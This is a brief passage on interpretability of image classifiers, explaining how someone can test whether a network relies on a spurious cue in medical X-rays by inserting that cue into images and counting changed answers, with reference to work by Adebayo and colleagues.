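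It is easy to tell whether a feature responds to the right thing when the object is a duck, but in an X-ray, a person without medical training may not know whether a faint pattern is a sign of disease or a mark left by the scanner. Someone who suspects a particular cue can add it to other images and count how many of the network's answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they built their networks.
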